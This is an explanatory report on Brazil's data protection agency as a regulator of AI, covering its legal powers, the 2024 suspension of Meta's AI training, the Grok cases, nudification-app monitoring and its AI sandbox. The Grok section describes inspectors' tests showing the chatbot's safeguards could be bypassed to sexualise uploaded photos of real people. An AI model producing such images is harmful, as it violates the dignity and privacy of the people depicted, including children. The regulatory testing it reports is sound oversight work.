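# Brazil's data protection agency (ANPD) as a regulator of AI

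## What the ANPD is and how it became a regulatory agency

The National Data Protection Agency (Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados, ANPD) is the federal body that enforces Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD). It was called the National Data Protection Authority until September 2025. It now also enforces a 2025 law on the safety of children online and, since May 2026, a set of duties for internet platforms generally.

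Brazil has no general AI law in force. Bills before Congress would make the ANPD the coordinator of AI regulation, but its current authority over AI comes from data protection law and, more recently, the platform rules. Developers train models on text, photographs and recordings that contain personal data, and banks, schools and public offices use the resulting systems to make decisions about people. The LGPD covers both activities, regardless of the technology used. On that basis, the ANPD suspended Meta's use of Brazilians' personal data for AI training in 2024 and later opened a sandbox, a programme in which companies test AI products under its supervision. Lucas Anjos, head of the agency's technological innovation department, told a privacy seminar that AI was already among the main concerns of its inspectors and rule-writers, whatever happened to the bills (Lobato, 2026, *ANPD terá centro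 de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*).

### The data protection law

Under the LGPD (Law 13,709 of 2018), anyone who uses personal data needs one of the legal bases listed in the statute. Article 7 lists ten, including consent, the performance of a contract and legitimate interest. Legitimate interest matters most to AI developers because it does not require consent, which is impractical to get from millions of people. A company relying on it must use only the data it strictly needs and must weigh its interest against people's rights and reasonable expectations. For sensitive data, such as data on health, religion, politics, ethnicity or sexual life, the law allows fewer bases and excludes legitimate interest.

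Article 14 gives children extra protection by requiring that any use of their data serve their best interest. The ANPD decided in 2023 that companies may rely on the ordinary legal bases for children's data, so long as the child's best interest prevails in each case.

Article 20 lets a person request a review of any decision that a system makes without human involvement and that affects their interests, including credit scoring and profiling. The company must explain its criteria on request. If it cites trade secrecy, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination. The article does not require a human reviewer, so a company could automate the review too.

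Several of these rules applied when Paraná, a southern state, used facial recognition in its public schools. A face scan that identifies someone is biometric data, which the LGPD counts as sensitive, and the people scanned were mostly children. The ANPD did not need an AI statute to investigate. *Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar* (Queiroz, 2026) reported that the agency's inspectors found five irregularities. They judged the legal basis inadequate, saw no proof that the system was secure or brought any benefit, and concluded that the state education department had obstructed their work.

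Sanctions run from a warning to a ban on processing data. A fine can reach 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil in the previous year, capped at R$50 million per violation. The law does not allow fines against public bodies, so Paraná risks only the other sanctions. The ANPD has two other tools that come up often in AI cases. A preventive measure is an urgent, provisional order that the ANPD can issue before deciding whether anyone broke the law. A compliance plan is a company's list of corrective steps with deadlines, which the ANPD can accept and then monitor.

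### From presidential office to agency

The ANPD is younger than the law. Its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026), the first annual report it published as an agency, describes its origins. A provisional measure created the body inside the Presidency of the Republic in December 2018, and it began work in November 2020, when the ANPD's first president took office. It could decide cases without anyone's approval, but the Presidency supplied its budget and administration. It had 36 appointed posts and no staff of its own, so everyone came on loan from other public institutions.

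In 2022 Congress gave the ANPD separate legal personality as a special autarchy, a public body outside the direct structure of government. In January 2023 a decree attached it to the Ministry of Justice and Public Security, which took over the administrative support that the Presidency had provided. On 17 September 2025 the government issued Provisional Measure 1,317, which turned the authority into a regulatory agency. A provisional measure has the force of law at once but lapses unless Congress converts it into law. Congress converted this one with Law 15,352 of 25 February 2026. Decree 12,881 of March 2026 set out a new internal structure, which has been in effect since 8 April.

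*Sumário Executivo de Medida Provisória*, by the Senate's legislative consultants, lists the changes that came with the ANPD's new status. The LGPD now describes the ANPD as having functional, technical, decision-making, administrative and financial autonomy, and the ANPD falls under the 2019 law that governs Brazil's other regulatory agencies. It gained an internal audit office and a career of its own, with 200 posts for specialists in data protection regulation. The government paid for these posts by abolishing 797 vacant clerical posts elsewhere in the civil service. Until the end of 2028, other federal bodies may not refuse the ANPD's requests to borrow their staff.

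A board of five directors makes the agency's decisions. The President of the Republic chooses the directors, and Congress must approve them. New directors serve five-year terms, up from four. In a sanction case, a unit of the inspection department decides first, and the company can appeal to the board. A council of 23 members from government and civil society advises the agency but has no say in individual cases.

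The ANPD's staff has grown quickly, though mostly not through the new career. It rose from 50 people in 2021 to 412 in October 2026, according to figures from the agency's sixth-anniversary review reported by Queiroz (2026) in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD*. Of the 412, 188 were on loan from other bodies and 171 were temporary. The ANPD put the total at about 500 at the seminar that Lobato covered in September, but the two counts may include different kinds of worker, and the itemised one looks more reliable. None of the 200 specialist posts had a permanent holder. The first recruitment exam will fill 50 of them, with tests in 2027, according to Gullino (2026) in *ANPD confirma banca do seu primeiro concurso, com 50 vagas imediatas*.

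### New duties over AI services

The ANPD's responsibilities grew much larger when its status changed. On the same day in September 2025, Brazil adopted the ECA Digital (Law 15,211), a statute to protect children and adolescents online, and a decree named the ANPD as its enforcer. The statute covers digital products aimed at minors or likely to be used by them, so it can cover a general-purpose chatbot. It contains rules on age checks, parental supervision, video games and advertising. Decree 12,880 of March 2026 added more detailed rules, including provisions on generative AI.

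Two decrees of 20 May 2026 extended the ANPD's role beyond the protection of children. Decree 12,975 amended the regulations under the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's basic internet law of 2014. It requires platforms to run complaint channels, take care not to spread content connected with serious crimes, act on notices of illegal content and police paid advertising. A new Article 19-A gives the ANPD the power to regulate these duties, inspect compliance and investigate breaches. Decree 12,976 concerns online violence against women. It prohibits using AI, or any other technology that alters a victim's image or voice, to create or modify intimate content of another person, and it also names the ANPD as the enforcer.

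These powers are in force, but their legal bases differ. The LGPD and the ECA Digital are statutes, while the May decrees are acts of the executive that a later president could revoke without a vote in Congress. Decree 12,975 partly addresses this weakness by tying the ANPD's role to the Marco Civil, the LGPD and the ECA Digital, so a company that contested the decree would still face the duties in those three laws.

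The agency began using its wider remit within months. In August 2026 it suspended live streams on Discord, a chat platform popular with teenagers. Panho (2026), in *Novo ‘xerife’ das redes no Brasil, agência mira WhatsApp, Instagram, ChatGPT*, reported that the agency would next check whether other platforms and AI tools were following the Marco Civil rules. The suspension also drew complaints that the ANPD had been slow. The agency responded by opening a web page where people can report social networks and apps, according to Correio do Povo's *Após críticas, ANPD cria página para receber denúncias contra redes sociais*.

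### The monitoring of "nudification" apps

The clearest application of the May decrees to AI so far concerns apps that turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. In August, the ANPD (2026) set out its method in an operational plan and a technical note. Its board had scheduled the work for June and July, but the revised plan was to open the case in August and finish by November.

The first phase covered the app stores of Apple and Google and the providers of seven AI services: ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Copilot, Perplexity, Claude and DeepSeek. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is among the eight most used services according to the ANPD's data, but the agency left it out because it was already inspecting Grok separately.

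The ANPD also drew up a list of suspect apps, starting with names from the Justice Ministry and from Derechos Digitales, a digital rights group that had studied deepfake apps with the Peruvian organisation Situada. Officials then removed apps that were no longer available or lacked the relevant functions. They asked the two stores how many times Brazilians had downloaded each remaining app between April and July 2026, who was responsible for it, and which significant apps the list had missed.

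In the second phase, the ANPD would rank the apps by these figures and select enough of them to cover at least 95% of downloads in Brazil. It would then send each selected developer a letter asking what they do to prevent abuse. It would email the letter to developers without a Brazilian address and publish a notice if that failed. The ANPD asked for short answers, preferably "yes" or "no" with a brief justification, and warned that it could refer companies to the sanctions unit if they replied late or not at all.

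The questions are about systems, not individual images. The ANPD asks whether the AI services have filters, blocks and detection tools, and whether they work. It also looks at how the app stores approve apps and when they remove them. At the end, officials write a technical note and decide whether to refer anyone for inspection or punishment.

Starting with the app stores is a sensible way to find small developers who may be anywhere in the world, and the 95% target keeps the agency from pursuing hundreds of apps that almost nobody uses. But the download figures come from Apple and Google, which are under scrutiny in the same case, and the calculation would miss nudification services that run on websites, because they have no store downloads. It is also unclear how much a yes-or-no questionnaire can show about whether a filter works, unless the ANPD also tests the products itself.

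No result appears to have come out by early December 2026. The nearest development was a related operation at the end of November, in which the ANPD, the Justice Ministry and the Federal Police checked platforms' safeguards against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, as Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026) reported.

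### Capacity against remit

The main dispute about the ANPD is whether it can handle all this. Its best evidence that it can is the TikTok case. On 25 August 2026 the ANPD (2026) announced a fine of R$153.7 million against ByteDance, TikTok's owner, for using the data of children and adolescents without a valid legal basis. This included data from minors with registered accounts and from minors who watched the feed without one. The agency also found that TikTok had not done enough to keep minors out and could not show that its safeguards worked. *TikTok pode ter coletado dados de 20% das crianças brasileiras* (Andrade, 2026) reports the agency's estimate that the company may have collected data on about 20% of Brazilian children within one year.

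The total could exceed R$50 million because the fine covers five violations, at about R$31 million each on average. ByteDance must also delete the data. Separately, it committed to a compliance plan that gives users under 16 the strictest privacy settings by default, and gives anyone who watches without an account no advertising and very little personalisation. The board approved the plan on condition that TikTok also meet the age-check rules of the ECA Digital.

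According to the law firm TozziniFreire, the ANPD imposed only one fine in its first two years of enforcement, for R$14,400. ByteDance's penalty was about ten thousand times larger, which substantially raises the risk companies face. But the penalty was still open to appeal when the ANPD announced it, and Queiroz noted that the anniversary review did not make clear whether ByteDance had paid.

Queiroz counted 36 sanction cases since 2020, of which 28 were still open in October 2026. The ANPD concluded none in 2025. The cases it concluded in 2024 had taken an average of 609 days, up from 474 in 2023 and compared with a baseline of 288.

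The backlog of 28 open cases may reflect a burst of new enforcement at least as much as old neglect. In *O novo normal da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*, the lawyer Palhares (2026) counted 24 new sanction cases in the first seven months of 2026. If the two counts use the same definition, most of the open cases are less than a year old. Many of the cases are also simple. Twenty-one involve organisations that did not reply when the ANPD asked 56 organisations whether they had named a data protection officer and opened a channel for the public. Another 27 of the 56 corrected everything without a penalty, in line with the agency's policy of preferring guidance and correction to punishment.

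Rule-making has also lagged, with more direct consequences for AI. The ANPD published no new regulation from its agenda in 2025. By October 2026 it had finished or closed two of the 19 items planned for 2025 and 2026, and the items on AI, biometric data and anonymisation were still outstanding. Companies therefore have to rely on the LGPD's general principles and what they can infer from individual cases. The proposed agenda for 2027 and 2028 includes automated decisions and generative AI.

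The ANPD has responded to these criticisms mostly by pointing to the staff and equipment it is adding. In its annual report, it promised to strengthen its inspection and rule-making teams with temporary and borrowed staff and to train them in the agency's new duties. It is also building an AI centre inside its innovation laboratory, which Anjos described as a way to acquire the equipment and specialists needed to examine AI systems. Lobato reported that Anjos's department grew from 17 people in April 2026 to 43 by September. This seems the right kind of investment for an agency that has to judge whether a filter works. But the centre was still being set up in September, and temporary contracts last five years at most.

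The ANPD hires consultants for some of its studies. *ANPD paga R$ 82,8 mil por consultoria para estudos* (Queiroz, 2026) describes five consultancies at R$82,846.72 each, on subjects that include AI, digital advertising and the protection of children. The ANPD pays for them through the United Nations Development Programme, to which it has transferred about R$5.4 million of public money for a wider project. Queiroz objected that the studies concern the agency's core work, and that candidates needed a doctorate but it could be in any field. Two of the five people selected had previously sat on the ANPD's advisory council, one of them as its chair. However, the selection was public, candidates also needed relevant professional experience, and Queiroz found no sign that the ANPD had written the rules to favour anyone. The sums are small, and the more serious worry is that the consultants will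 take their knowledge with them when they leave. That risk depends on whether the ANPD can fill the posts in its specialist career.

Low pay may make that difficult. In late November the ANPD opened the job of leading its data-breach unit to candidates from outside the civil service, at R$14,419.69 a month. That is about half of what a comparable manager earns in the private sector, according to *ANPD abre ao mercado comando da área que investiga vazamentos de dados* (Queiroz, 2026).

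Iagê Miola signed the order opening that post as interim president. Miola, one of the directors, had taken over when Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Júnior left in November 2026 at the end of an exceptional six-year term. President Jair Bolsonaro had chosen Ortunho Júnior, a retired army colonel, in 2020.

The vacancy coincides with a dispute over who in the government writes the rules for platforms. In September, Machado da Costa (2026) reported in *Setor de tecnologia teme esvaziamento da ANPD na regulação das big techs* that technology companies feared a new Justice Ministry initiative would weaken the agency's role. Companies have a reason to defend their own regulator, since a single agency with published procedures is easier to plan around than several arms of government competing for the same authority.

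The law gives the ANPD a fair amount of protection from ministerial control. The 2019 statute on regulatory agencies rules out hierarchical subordination to a ministry and gives directors fixed terms, so the minister cannot overturn a decision such as the TikTok fine. The ANPD's powers are less well protected than its decisions, because its authority under the May decrees came from the executive, which could assign part of it elsewhere. In practice, the ANPD and the ministry also work closely together. The ministry supplied names for the nudification list and joined the November checks on AI-generated abuse images.

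## The 2024 suspension of Meta's AI training

The ANPD's best-known AI case began in June 2024, before the ANPD became an agency. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, changed its privacy policy so that from 26 June it could train generative AI on people's public posts, including text, photographs, audio and video. Facebook alone had about 102 million active users in Brazil.

Meta had announced the same change in Europe three weeks earlier. It notified users in the European Union and the United Kingdom by email and in the Facebook app on 4 June, according to the complaint that the consumer group Idec (2024) later sent to the ANPD. Meta sent Brazilian users no such notice. Noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, complained about the change to 11 national data protection authorities.

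Idec filed its complaint on the day the policy took effect, and the ANPD acted six days later. Idec has since said that its complaint led to the ANPD's order. In a later technical note, the ANPD (2025) confirmed that Idec had filed the complaint, but the agency formally opened the inspection on its own initiative.

### The order of 2 July

On 2 July 2024 the ANPD's board ordered Meta to immediately stop using personal data for AI training in Brazil, and suspended the part of the new policy that allowed this use. The order was a preventive measure, so it was provisional and rested on evidence of a serious and urgent risk. It applied to all of Meta's products and protected even people who had never had an account, as BOOM's *Meta Faces Suspension Of AI Privacy Policy In Brazil* reported.

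Meta faced a fine of R$50,000 for each day of non-compliance, according to *Brazil*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's regulation database. At that rate, Meta would have owed R$50 million, the LGPD's cap for a single violation, after 1,000 days. The fine is very unlikely to have been the main pressure on a company of Meta's size.

The board adopted the reasoning of Vote 11/2024, written by Director Miriam Wimmer, who drew on a technical report from the inspection department. Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* describes four grounds: legitimate interest, transparency, the opt-out and children's data.

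Meta relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis for the training. *Nota 004.2024. Decisao da ANPD sobre IA generativa* (2024), a statement by Data Privacy Brasil in support of the order, quotes Wimmer's view that there were "strong indications" that this basis did not apply. One reason was that posts and photographs can reveal a person's religion, politics or sexual life, and the LGPD does not allow legitimate interest for sensitive data. The other was that, even without sensitive data, a company must respect what people could reasonably expect. Users had mostly posted to keep in touch with friends and family, in some cases long before the policy changed, and could not have foreseen that Meta would use the material to train AI.

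A company can address the argument about people's expectations by telling them clearly what it plans to do and letting them refuse. The argument about sensitive data is harder to address, because a company cannot easily remove every trace of religion or politics from millions of posts. If the ANPD applied that argument strictly, few developers could train on Brazilian social media without consent. The LGPD lists other legal bases for processing sensitive data, such as public policy, health care and fraud prevention, but none obviously fits the training of a commercial chatbot.

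The ANPD based its transparency objection on the contrast with Europe. Brazilians could learn of the change only by visiting Meta's privacy policy page. The ANPD's guidance on legitimate interest requires a company to state the purpose and duration of the processing, as well as people's rights and how to exercise them. The inspectors were especially concerned about people who did not use Meta's services but whose data might appear in other people's posts, since these people had even less reason to read the policy.

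Meta let Brazilians opt out, but the inspectors counted eight steps to reach the form, through an interface they considered complex. They noted that Europeans did not have to go through these steps. The difficulty was harder to excuse because the ANPD had already told Meta in 2021 to bring its privacy policy fully into line with the LGPD.

The last ground concerned children. When a company relies on legitimate interest for children's data, the ANPD expects a documented balancing test. The company must explain what it considers the child's best interest to be, how it weighed that interest against its own, and why the processing does not create excessive risk. Meta's policy contained no explanation of how AI training would benefit children and no measures to reduce the risks to them.

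A few weeks earlier, in June 2024, Human Rights Watch had reported that LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators, contained links to identifiable photographs of Brazilian children. It found 170 such photographs after checking a tiny fraction of the dataset. Meta did not compile LAION-5B, but the finding showed how easily family photographs can end up in training data.

### Meta's response and the decision of 10 July

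Meta called the order a "setback for innovation" and said it would delay the benefits of AI for Brazilians. According to a legal commentary in Migalhas, Meta had made a similar argument in Europe, where it also claimed to be more transparent than Google and OpenAI. The transparency claim was weaker in Brazil, where Meta had not sent users the notices that Europeans received.

In July Meta also paused its AI assistant in Brazil, TRPlane reported. The ANPD's order had stopped only the training, so the pause appears to have been Meta's own choice. Meta may have been acting out of legal caution, or trying to show Brazilians what they could lose because of the order.

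Meta asked the board to lift the suspension or, failing that, to give it more time to certify that it had complied. On 10 July the board upheld the suspension, following Vote 19/2024 by Director Joacil Rael. Meta had described measures to reduce the risks, but gave no dates for them and no evidence that any were already working. The board said it would reconsider when Meta produced a work plan with a timetable.

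The board did agree to extend the deadline for Meta to certify that the training had stopped. Meta originally had five working days, and the board accepted that confirming this so quickly was "technically unfeasible", but did not explain why in its decision. The board also gave Meta five more working days to submit its compliance plan.

The extension revealed a weakness in such orders. The ANPD could forbid the training within days, but it depended on Meta to confirm that the training had stopped.

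### The compliance plan

On 30 August the board accepted Meta's plan and lifted the suspension for adults' data. It did not publish the whole plan, but the decision and the ANPD's announcement described its main terms:

- Meta would notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before the new processing began.
- It would provide a direct link to a simpler opt-out form, open to people without an account as well as to users.
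- It would rewrite its privacy notice and the banners on its privacy page to explain the training and the right to object.
- During pre-training, the first stage of training a model, it would pseudonymise data, which means replacing or removing details that directly identify someone. It would also protect the data against attempts to re-identify people.
- It would not train on the data of under-18s.

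Meta began sending the notices on 3 September, according to Reuters' *Brazil* (2024). If it kept to the 30-day term, it could not have resumed training on Brazilians' posts until early October, three months after the order.

Meta's commitment to keep children's data out of training may cover only data from minors' own accounts, which is how Digital Policy Alert describes it. If so, the training data could still include a photograph of a child on a parent's public account, or posts by a 14-year-old who had registered as an adult. The ANPD's decision did not specify how Meta would exclude children's data. The agency's later findings against TikTok included weak barriers to minors.

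### What the ANPD left undecided

The board did not rule on whether legitimate interest can support AI training. It said the question needed further examination in the inspection, which continued after the board lifted the suspension. It also left unclear whether Meta had used Brazilians' data before the order and, if so, what should happen to that data.

The ANPD does not appear to have published a final decision in the proceeding, number 00261.004529/2024-36, by early December 2026, and there is no sign that it has closed the case. The case was still at the inspection stage in 2025, according to an ANPD note from that year. This stage comes before any sanction proceeding. Idec and Instituto Alana, a children's rights organisation, had asked to take part, and the inspection department used their requests to propose general rules for outside groups.

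Under those rules, a group has 120 days from the opening of a case to ask to join. A group that the department admits normally makes one submission, within 40 working days, and sees only the public documents. The ANPD reasoned that such groups are there to improve the decision and are not parties with a right to answer everything the company files. These limits reduce delays and protect trade secrets, but they also mean that much of the argument about how Meta trains its models takes place between Meta and the agency.

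The ANPD arguably achieved a lot with its order. It stopped a very large company within a week of the policy taking effect, at a time when its sanction cases took well over a year. Within two months, Brazilians had secured notices like those sent to Europeans and an easier way to refuse, which was also open to people without accounts. Lifting the order was also consistent with the purpose of a preventive measure, which is to avert urgent harm, because the board concluded that the plan had removed the urgency for adults.

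Meta's plan deals mainly with transparency and the opt-out. It responds to the argument that users would not expect their posts to be used for training, at least for people who read the notice, but does much less about sensitive data. Pseudonymisation removes direct identifiers, but a post about someone's church or illness still contains information about religion or health. The board had suspended the training partly because legitimate interest probably did not cover such data, then let it resume on the same legal basis without deciding whether it did.

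On balance, the order worked well as an emergency remedy, but the ANPD should have followed it with a ruling. Delay favours Meta because a company cannot simply delete a person's posts from a model already trained on them, so the longer the case stays open, the less a finding against Meta could change. Without a ruling, other developers also have no clear answer about their own training data. The ANPD can decide such questions, since it ruled on a company's legal basis in its TikTok decision of August 2026.

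### The cases against X over Grok

The ANPD next turned to the social network X, which was using its users' posts to train the chatbot Grok. In December 2024 the agency ordered X to take preventive and corrective measures in a case that included the use of children's data. According to Brownpipe's *ANPD determina adequações ao X sobre proteção de dados pessoais no Brasil*, the ANPD objected that X's terms allowed it to use data "for any purpose". The LGPD requires a specific purpose, so X had to rewrite its terms to say what it used the data for and how this affected people's privacy, and had to exclude data from private accounts.

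The problems resembled Meta's, but the ANPD put more weight on the wording of X's terms. Vague terms are easier to prove and correct than a failed balancing test. The harder question of whether X may train Grok on users' data at all was part of a separate inspection, which was still under way in January 2026.

By then, users were asking Grok to edit photographs of real women and children into sexualised images that anyone on X could see. The ANPD received a complaint from federal deputy Erika Hilton on 14 January 2026, and Idec, Instituto Alana and a digital policy office in the Presidency filed similar ones. In its technical note of 20 January, the ANPD (2026) cited a press estimate that Grok had produced about one nude or sexual image a minute over 24 hours.

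The inspectors had already run their own tests on free versions of Grok between 9 and 16 January. They used photographs of an official from their own unit and no images of children. When they asked for explicit images of a named person without supplying a photograph, Grok blurred the results, blocked downloads and refused to remove the blur. When they uploaded the official's photographs, it changed the clothes and placed the person in a sexualised setting. The tests showed that an ordinary user could get round Grok's safeguards without paying or using any special technique, but not how often the safeguards failed.

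X had told the ANPD during the inspection of Grok's training that its safety team considered the overall risks minimal. That assessment covered only text. The inspectors concluded that X had probably underestimated the dangers of its product and had a structural problem in how it governed personal data.

The inspectors first argued that a synthetic image of an identifiable person is personal data, even though the scene never happened. Making the image therefore counts as processing, and if it involves biometric data, the result is sensitive data. They found no legal basis for using people's photographs this way. People had not posted them to supply material for sexual images, and making a photograph public did not authorise such a different use. For children, the practice was plainly incompatible with their best interest.

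The inspectors also cited X's own rules against it. Since 2019 and 2020, X had banned non-consensual nudity and the sexual exploitation of minors, including manipulated and computer-generated images. Users could therefore expect X not to provide a tool for making such images. The inspectors rejected the idea that only the person typing the request was responsible, because X had deliberately built Grok into its network. App stores rated Grok as suitable from the age of 12, so X had even more reason to install strong safeguards.

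IAPP's *The Grok case in Brazil* suggested that this interpretation could bring any service that generates realistic images of real people under the LGPD, including services unrelated to sexual content. However, the reasoning comes from an inspection department, and neither the board nor a court is bound to extend it that far.

On the day of the note, the ANPD, the Federal Public Prosecutor's Office (MPF) and the National Consumer Secretariat (Senacon) jointly recommended that X immediately stop Grok from producing such images on every plan and version. They also recommended that X set up procedures within 30 days to find and remove the images already on the network. They called for the suspension of accounts that produced the images and for an assessment of Grok's impact on data protection.

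Acting together gave the three bodies arguments that the ANPD would not have had alone. As written, the Marco Civil protects platforms from liability for what users post until a court orders removal. The three bodies doubted that this protection applied, because Grok creates the image at the user's request, which makes X a co-author. In any case, the Supreme Federal Court had recently declared the rule partly unconstitutional. Under its ruling, a platform can be liable without a court order if it systematically fails to prevent the mass circulation of especially serious crimes, including crimes against women and children. The three bodies also argued that X might be misleading consumers by advertising rules it did not enforce. The ECA Digital was still a few weeks from taking effect, so they could cite it only as a sign of future duties.

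X announced restrictions, but on 11 February the three bodies found its measures insufficient and imposed further obligations, according to Digital Policy Alert. X had not supplied evidence that its measures worked. The ANPD had similarly refused to accept Meta's promises without proof in July 2024.

The Meta and Grok cases differ most in their possible remedies. Meta could address part of the ANPD's case with notices and an opt-out, because many people may accept AI training once they know about it. Better notices would not make it lawful for Grok to digitally undress someone without their consent. Compliance is also easier to check for Grok, because an official with a free account can test what images it produces. The ANPD needs Meta's internal records to know which posts the company used to train a model.

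Yet the ANPD was slower to use its strongest tool against X. Within six days it had ordered Meta to stop, but it started with a recommendation to X in a case that its own inspectors described as a serious threat to children. The inspectors had proposed a direct order only if joint action proved impossible. The ANPD also opened a separate proceeding on the images, and in August 2026 it was still inspecting Grok.

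## The sandbox for AI and data protection

In the Meta and Grok cases, the ANPD began its work after the products had reached the public, and it relied partly on what the companies chose to tell it. Its sandbox lets it study AI products earlier and more closely. Three small companies let the agency and a team from the University of São Paulo examine their products over six rounds of testing in exchange for guidance on complying with the LGPD.

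The sandbox project began before the Meta case. In May 2023 the ANPD formed a partnership with CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, and on 2 October it opened a public consultation. The consultation paper, *Sandbox Regulatório de Inteligência Artificial e Proteção de Dados no Brasil* (Guedes, Moraes and colleagues, 2023), explained that companies know far more about advanced AI than their regulators do, and that a sandbox would narrow that gap and produce evidence for future rules. Guedes and colleagues also expected the sandbox to strengthen the ANPD's position as the "potential central authority for AI regulation" in Brazil, so the agency had an institutional interest in the project's success. A bill before Congress would also give the ANPD a say over other regulators' sandboxes.

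### Why the ANPD chose algorithmic transparency

The sandbox's theme builds on the duty in Article 20 of the LGPD to explain automated decisions. Guedes and colleagues pointed out that this duty is limited, since it applies only when someone asks and companies can still withhold trade secrets.

It is also unclear what a good explanation would contain. The consultation paper distinguished interpretability (how far a human can understand a model or decision) from explainability (summarising the reasons for a system's behaviour). The LGPD mentions neither. A bank that scores loan applicants can at least list the factors it uses, but a language model has no comparable list. The ANPD wanted to find out how the duty could apply to generative AI.

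The paper's main cautionary example was a Dutch case in which the tax authorities used an automated system to look for benefit fraud. The system treated foreign-sounding names and dual nationality as signs of risk, and the government wrongly penalised tens of thousands of families. People in that position can't challenge the criteria unless they know what they are.

### Guidance without exemption

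Complementary Law 182 of 2021, Brazil's startup law, allows regulators to run sandboxes and to suspend some rules for the participants, but the ANPD chose not to suspend any. In *Voto nº 28/2024/DIR-MW/CD*, the opinion that the board adopted in January 2025, Wimmer (2024) stressed that participants must comply with the LGPD throughout.

If sandbox tests reveal a breach, the ANPD will offer guidance and work out a solution with the participating company. It will not open a sanction case over the tested product, as long as the company follows the sandbox rules and acts on the agency's advice promptly and in good faith.

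Two common objections to sandboxes are that they expose the public to unproven products and that companies can advertise their participation as official approval. The rules address the first by prohibiting tests in the open market, and the second by stating that participation does not certify compliance, a clause the ANPD added in response to the consultation. It is harder to answer the objection that the chosen companies receive expert advice and protection from sanctions that their competitors lack, and that a regulator that has helped to improve a product may become reluctant to criticise it.

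The board also changed who runs the sandbox. The draft had barred directors and the inspection department from the commission in charge, but Wimmer proposed that it preferably include representatives of both. Inspectors can learn a lot this way, but companies may be less candid because they reveal their weaknesses to colleagues of the people who may investigate them once the protection ends.

### From consultation to three companies

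The consultation drew 71 contributions, according to Legismap's *Ação foi mencionada em relatório sobre governança de inteligência artificial*. The board approved a 20-month programme for up to three participants, with extra points for startups, public bodies and projects using generative AI. The ANPD issued the call on 27 June 2025 and published the final selection on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority published results of regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence*.

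The selected companies were Metatext, Synapse and IA Greenworld. By the time testing began in March 2026, Prevvine had replaced Greenworld. The ANPD's *Resultado final do Edital nº 2/20025* (2025) explains the choice of replacement, as it ranks Greenworld third with 14.10 points and Prevvine fourth with 14.00. The ANPD does not appear to have explained why Greenworld left.

Only six applicants appear in that ranking, which suggests that interest was modest. The process was also slow, with almost two and a half years between the start of the consultation and the first test cycle. In that time, the ANPD suspended Meta's AI training and then let it resume.

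### How the tests work

The University of São Paulo's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (CIAAM) designed the method and does most of the technical work. The ANPD's *Metodologia de Testagem* describes the steps. Before testing, each company wrote a plan covering its product, data flows, risks and trade secrets. The plan became binding once the sandbox commission approved it. Each company also planned how to shut its project down safely, including what would happen to the personal data.

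There are six cycles. The first was for preparation, and each of the others has three phases:

- **Before the tests**, the company fills in forms about its model, data, security and stage of development, and identifies other regulators with a say over the product.
- **During the tests**, CIAAM runs trials suited to the product, ranks the risks by probability and impact, and discusses the results with the company and the ANPD.
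- **After the tests**, the company receives an individual opinion that guides the next cycle, and the ANPD records what it has learned about regulation.

The indicators compare each product with its own starting point. They include the share of promised safeguards in place, the risk that remains despite them and the chance that someone could re-identify people from the data. CIAAM checks the company's statements against documents, logs and test results, and marks each safeguard as working, in progress, planned or unproven. When Meta first asked the ANPD to lift the suspension, the agency found this kind of evidence missing.

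CIAAM also scores every company on an ethical framework based on UNESCO's recommendations on AI. The framework divides 100 points among seven subjects, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Brazil's ANPD keeps Synapse in AI sandbox despite scoring 45 of 100*. Human dignity and fundamental rights carry 20 points, while technical security carries 10. Transparency is the sandbox's main theme but carries only 15, so a company could explain its product badly and still do well overall. Each company scored itself in the first cycle, and outside specialists check the answers from the second cycle onwards.

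### Prevvine: a medical language model

Prevvine's STAIDOC is a medical AI system that uses language models adapted to Brazil. Its main data protection problem is that it handles health information, which is sensitive data. The ANPD's *1º Relatório Parcial de Monitoramento* explains how CIAAM connected STAIDOC to HarpIA, an open-source tool for evaluating language models. Five health professionals from different parts of Brazil would each write 30 prompts and judge the answers. HarpIA records the whole exchange and the judgement at each turn, so reviewers can find the point where a conversation goes wrong.

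If a doctor asks STAIDOC about a patient's symptoms, the ANPD's method calls for two layers of explanation. The first, written so that the doctor and patient can use it, would tell them what information the answer rests on and when they should not trust it. The second is a technical layer for auditors, with the model's version, the path the data took and enough records to reconstruct the answer. The first monitoring report called for more work on both layers, including wording suited to different audiences, the traceability of information, and ways to record and correct answers.

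An explanation can also go out of date when the system it describes changes, for example through an unannounced update to an outside model. The ANPD asks companies in its forms whether any outside model they connect to updates automatically, such as from version 4.5 to 4.6, and whether they get a warning. For the same reason, companies are not allowed to change their products while HarpIA tests are running.

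The example shows two difficulties with transparency. First, if the doctor makes the final decision, Article 20 probably does not apply, because the decision is not fully automated. The patient would then have to rely on the LGPD's general principle of transparency, which is less specific about what the company must explain. The sandbox rules cover both provisions, so the ANPD can at least study this situation. Second, detailed records make answers easier to check, but they also mean keeping more health data for longer.

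The second monitoring report, which covers events up to 31 July 2026, gave the first real results. Rijo reported that Prevvine gave itself 89 points and the specialists reduced this to 60. They also found that data Prevvine called anonymised was only pseudonymised. The LGPD does not apply to properly anonymised data, but it fully covers pseudonymised data, which can still be linked back to a person. In the third cycle, Prevvine has to show that its controls against re-identification work.

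This is the sandbox's most useful finding so far, because a company can misunderstand the label in good faith and an agency that reads only the company's paperwork could easily miss the mistake. The finding also shows the limits of Meta's 2024 promise to pseudonymise its training data, since that step also left the data subject to the law.

### Synapse: managing rail passengers

Synapse is developing Trajetto, a platform that uses real-time data to manage the flow of passengers on railways. *Inovação com propósito* (Steiw, 2025) reports that Synapse works with the data and AI centre of Insper, a Brazilian higher education institution. The preparatory meetings covered the image data that the system needs. Because a railway has to know how crowded a station platform is but rarely who is on it, the data protection problem is how to measure the crowd without tracking identifiable people.

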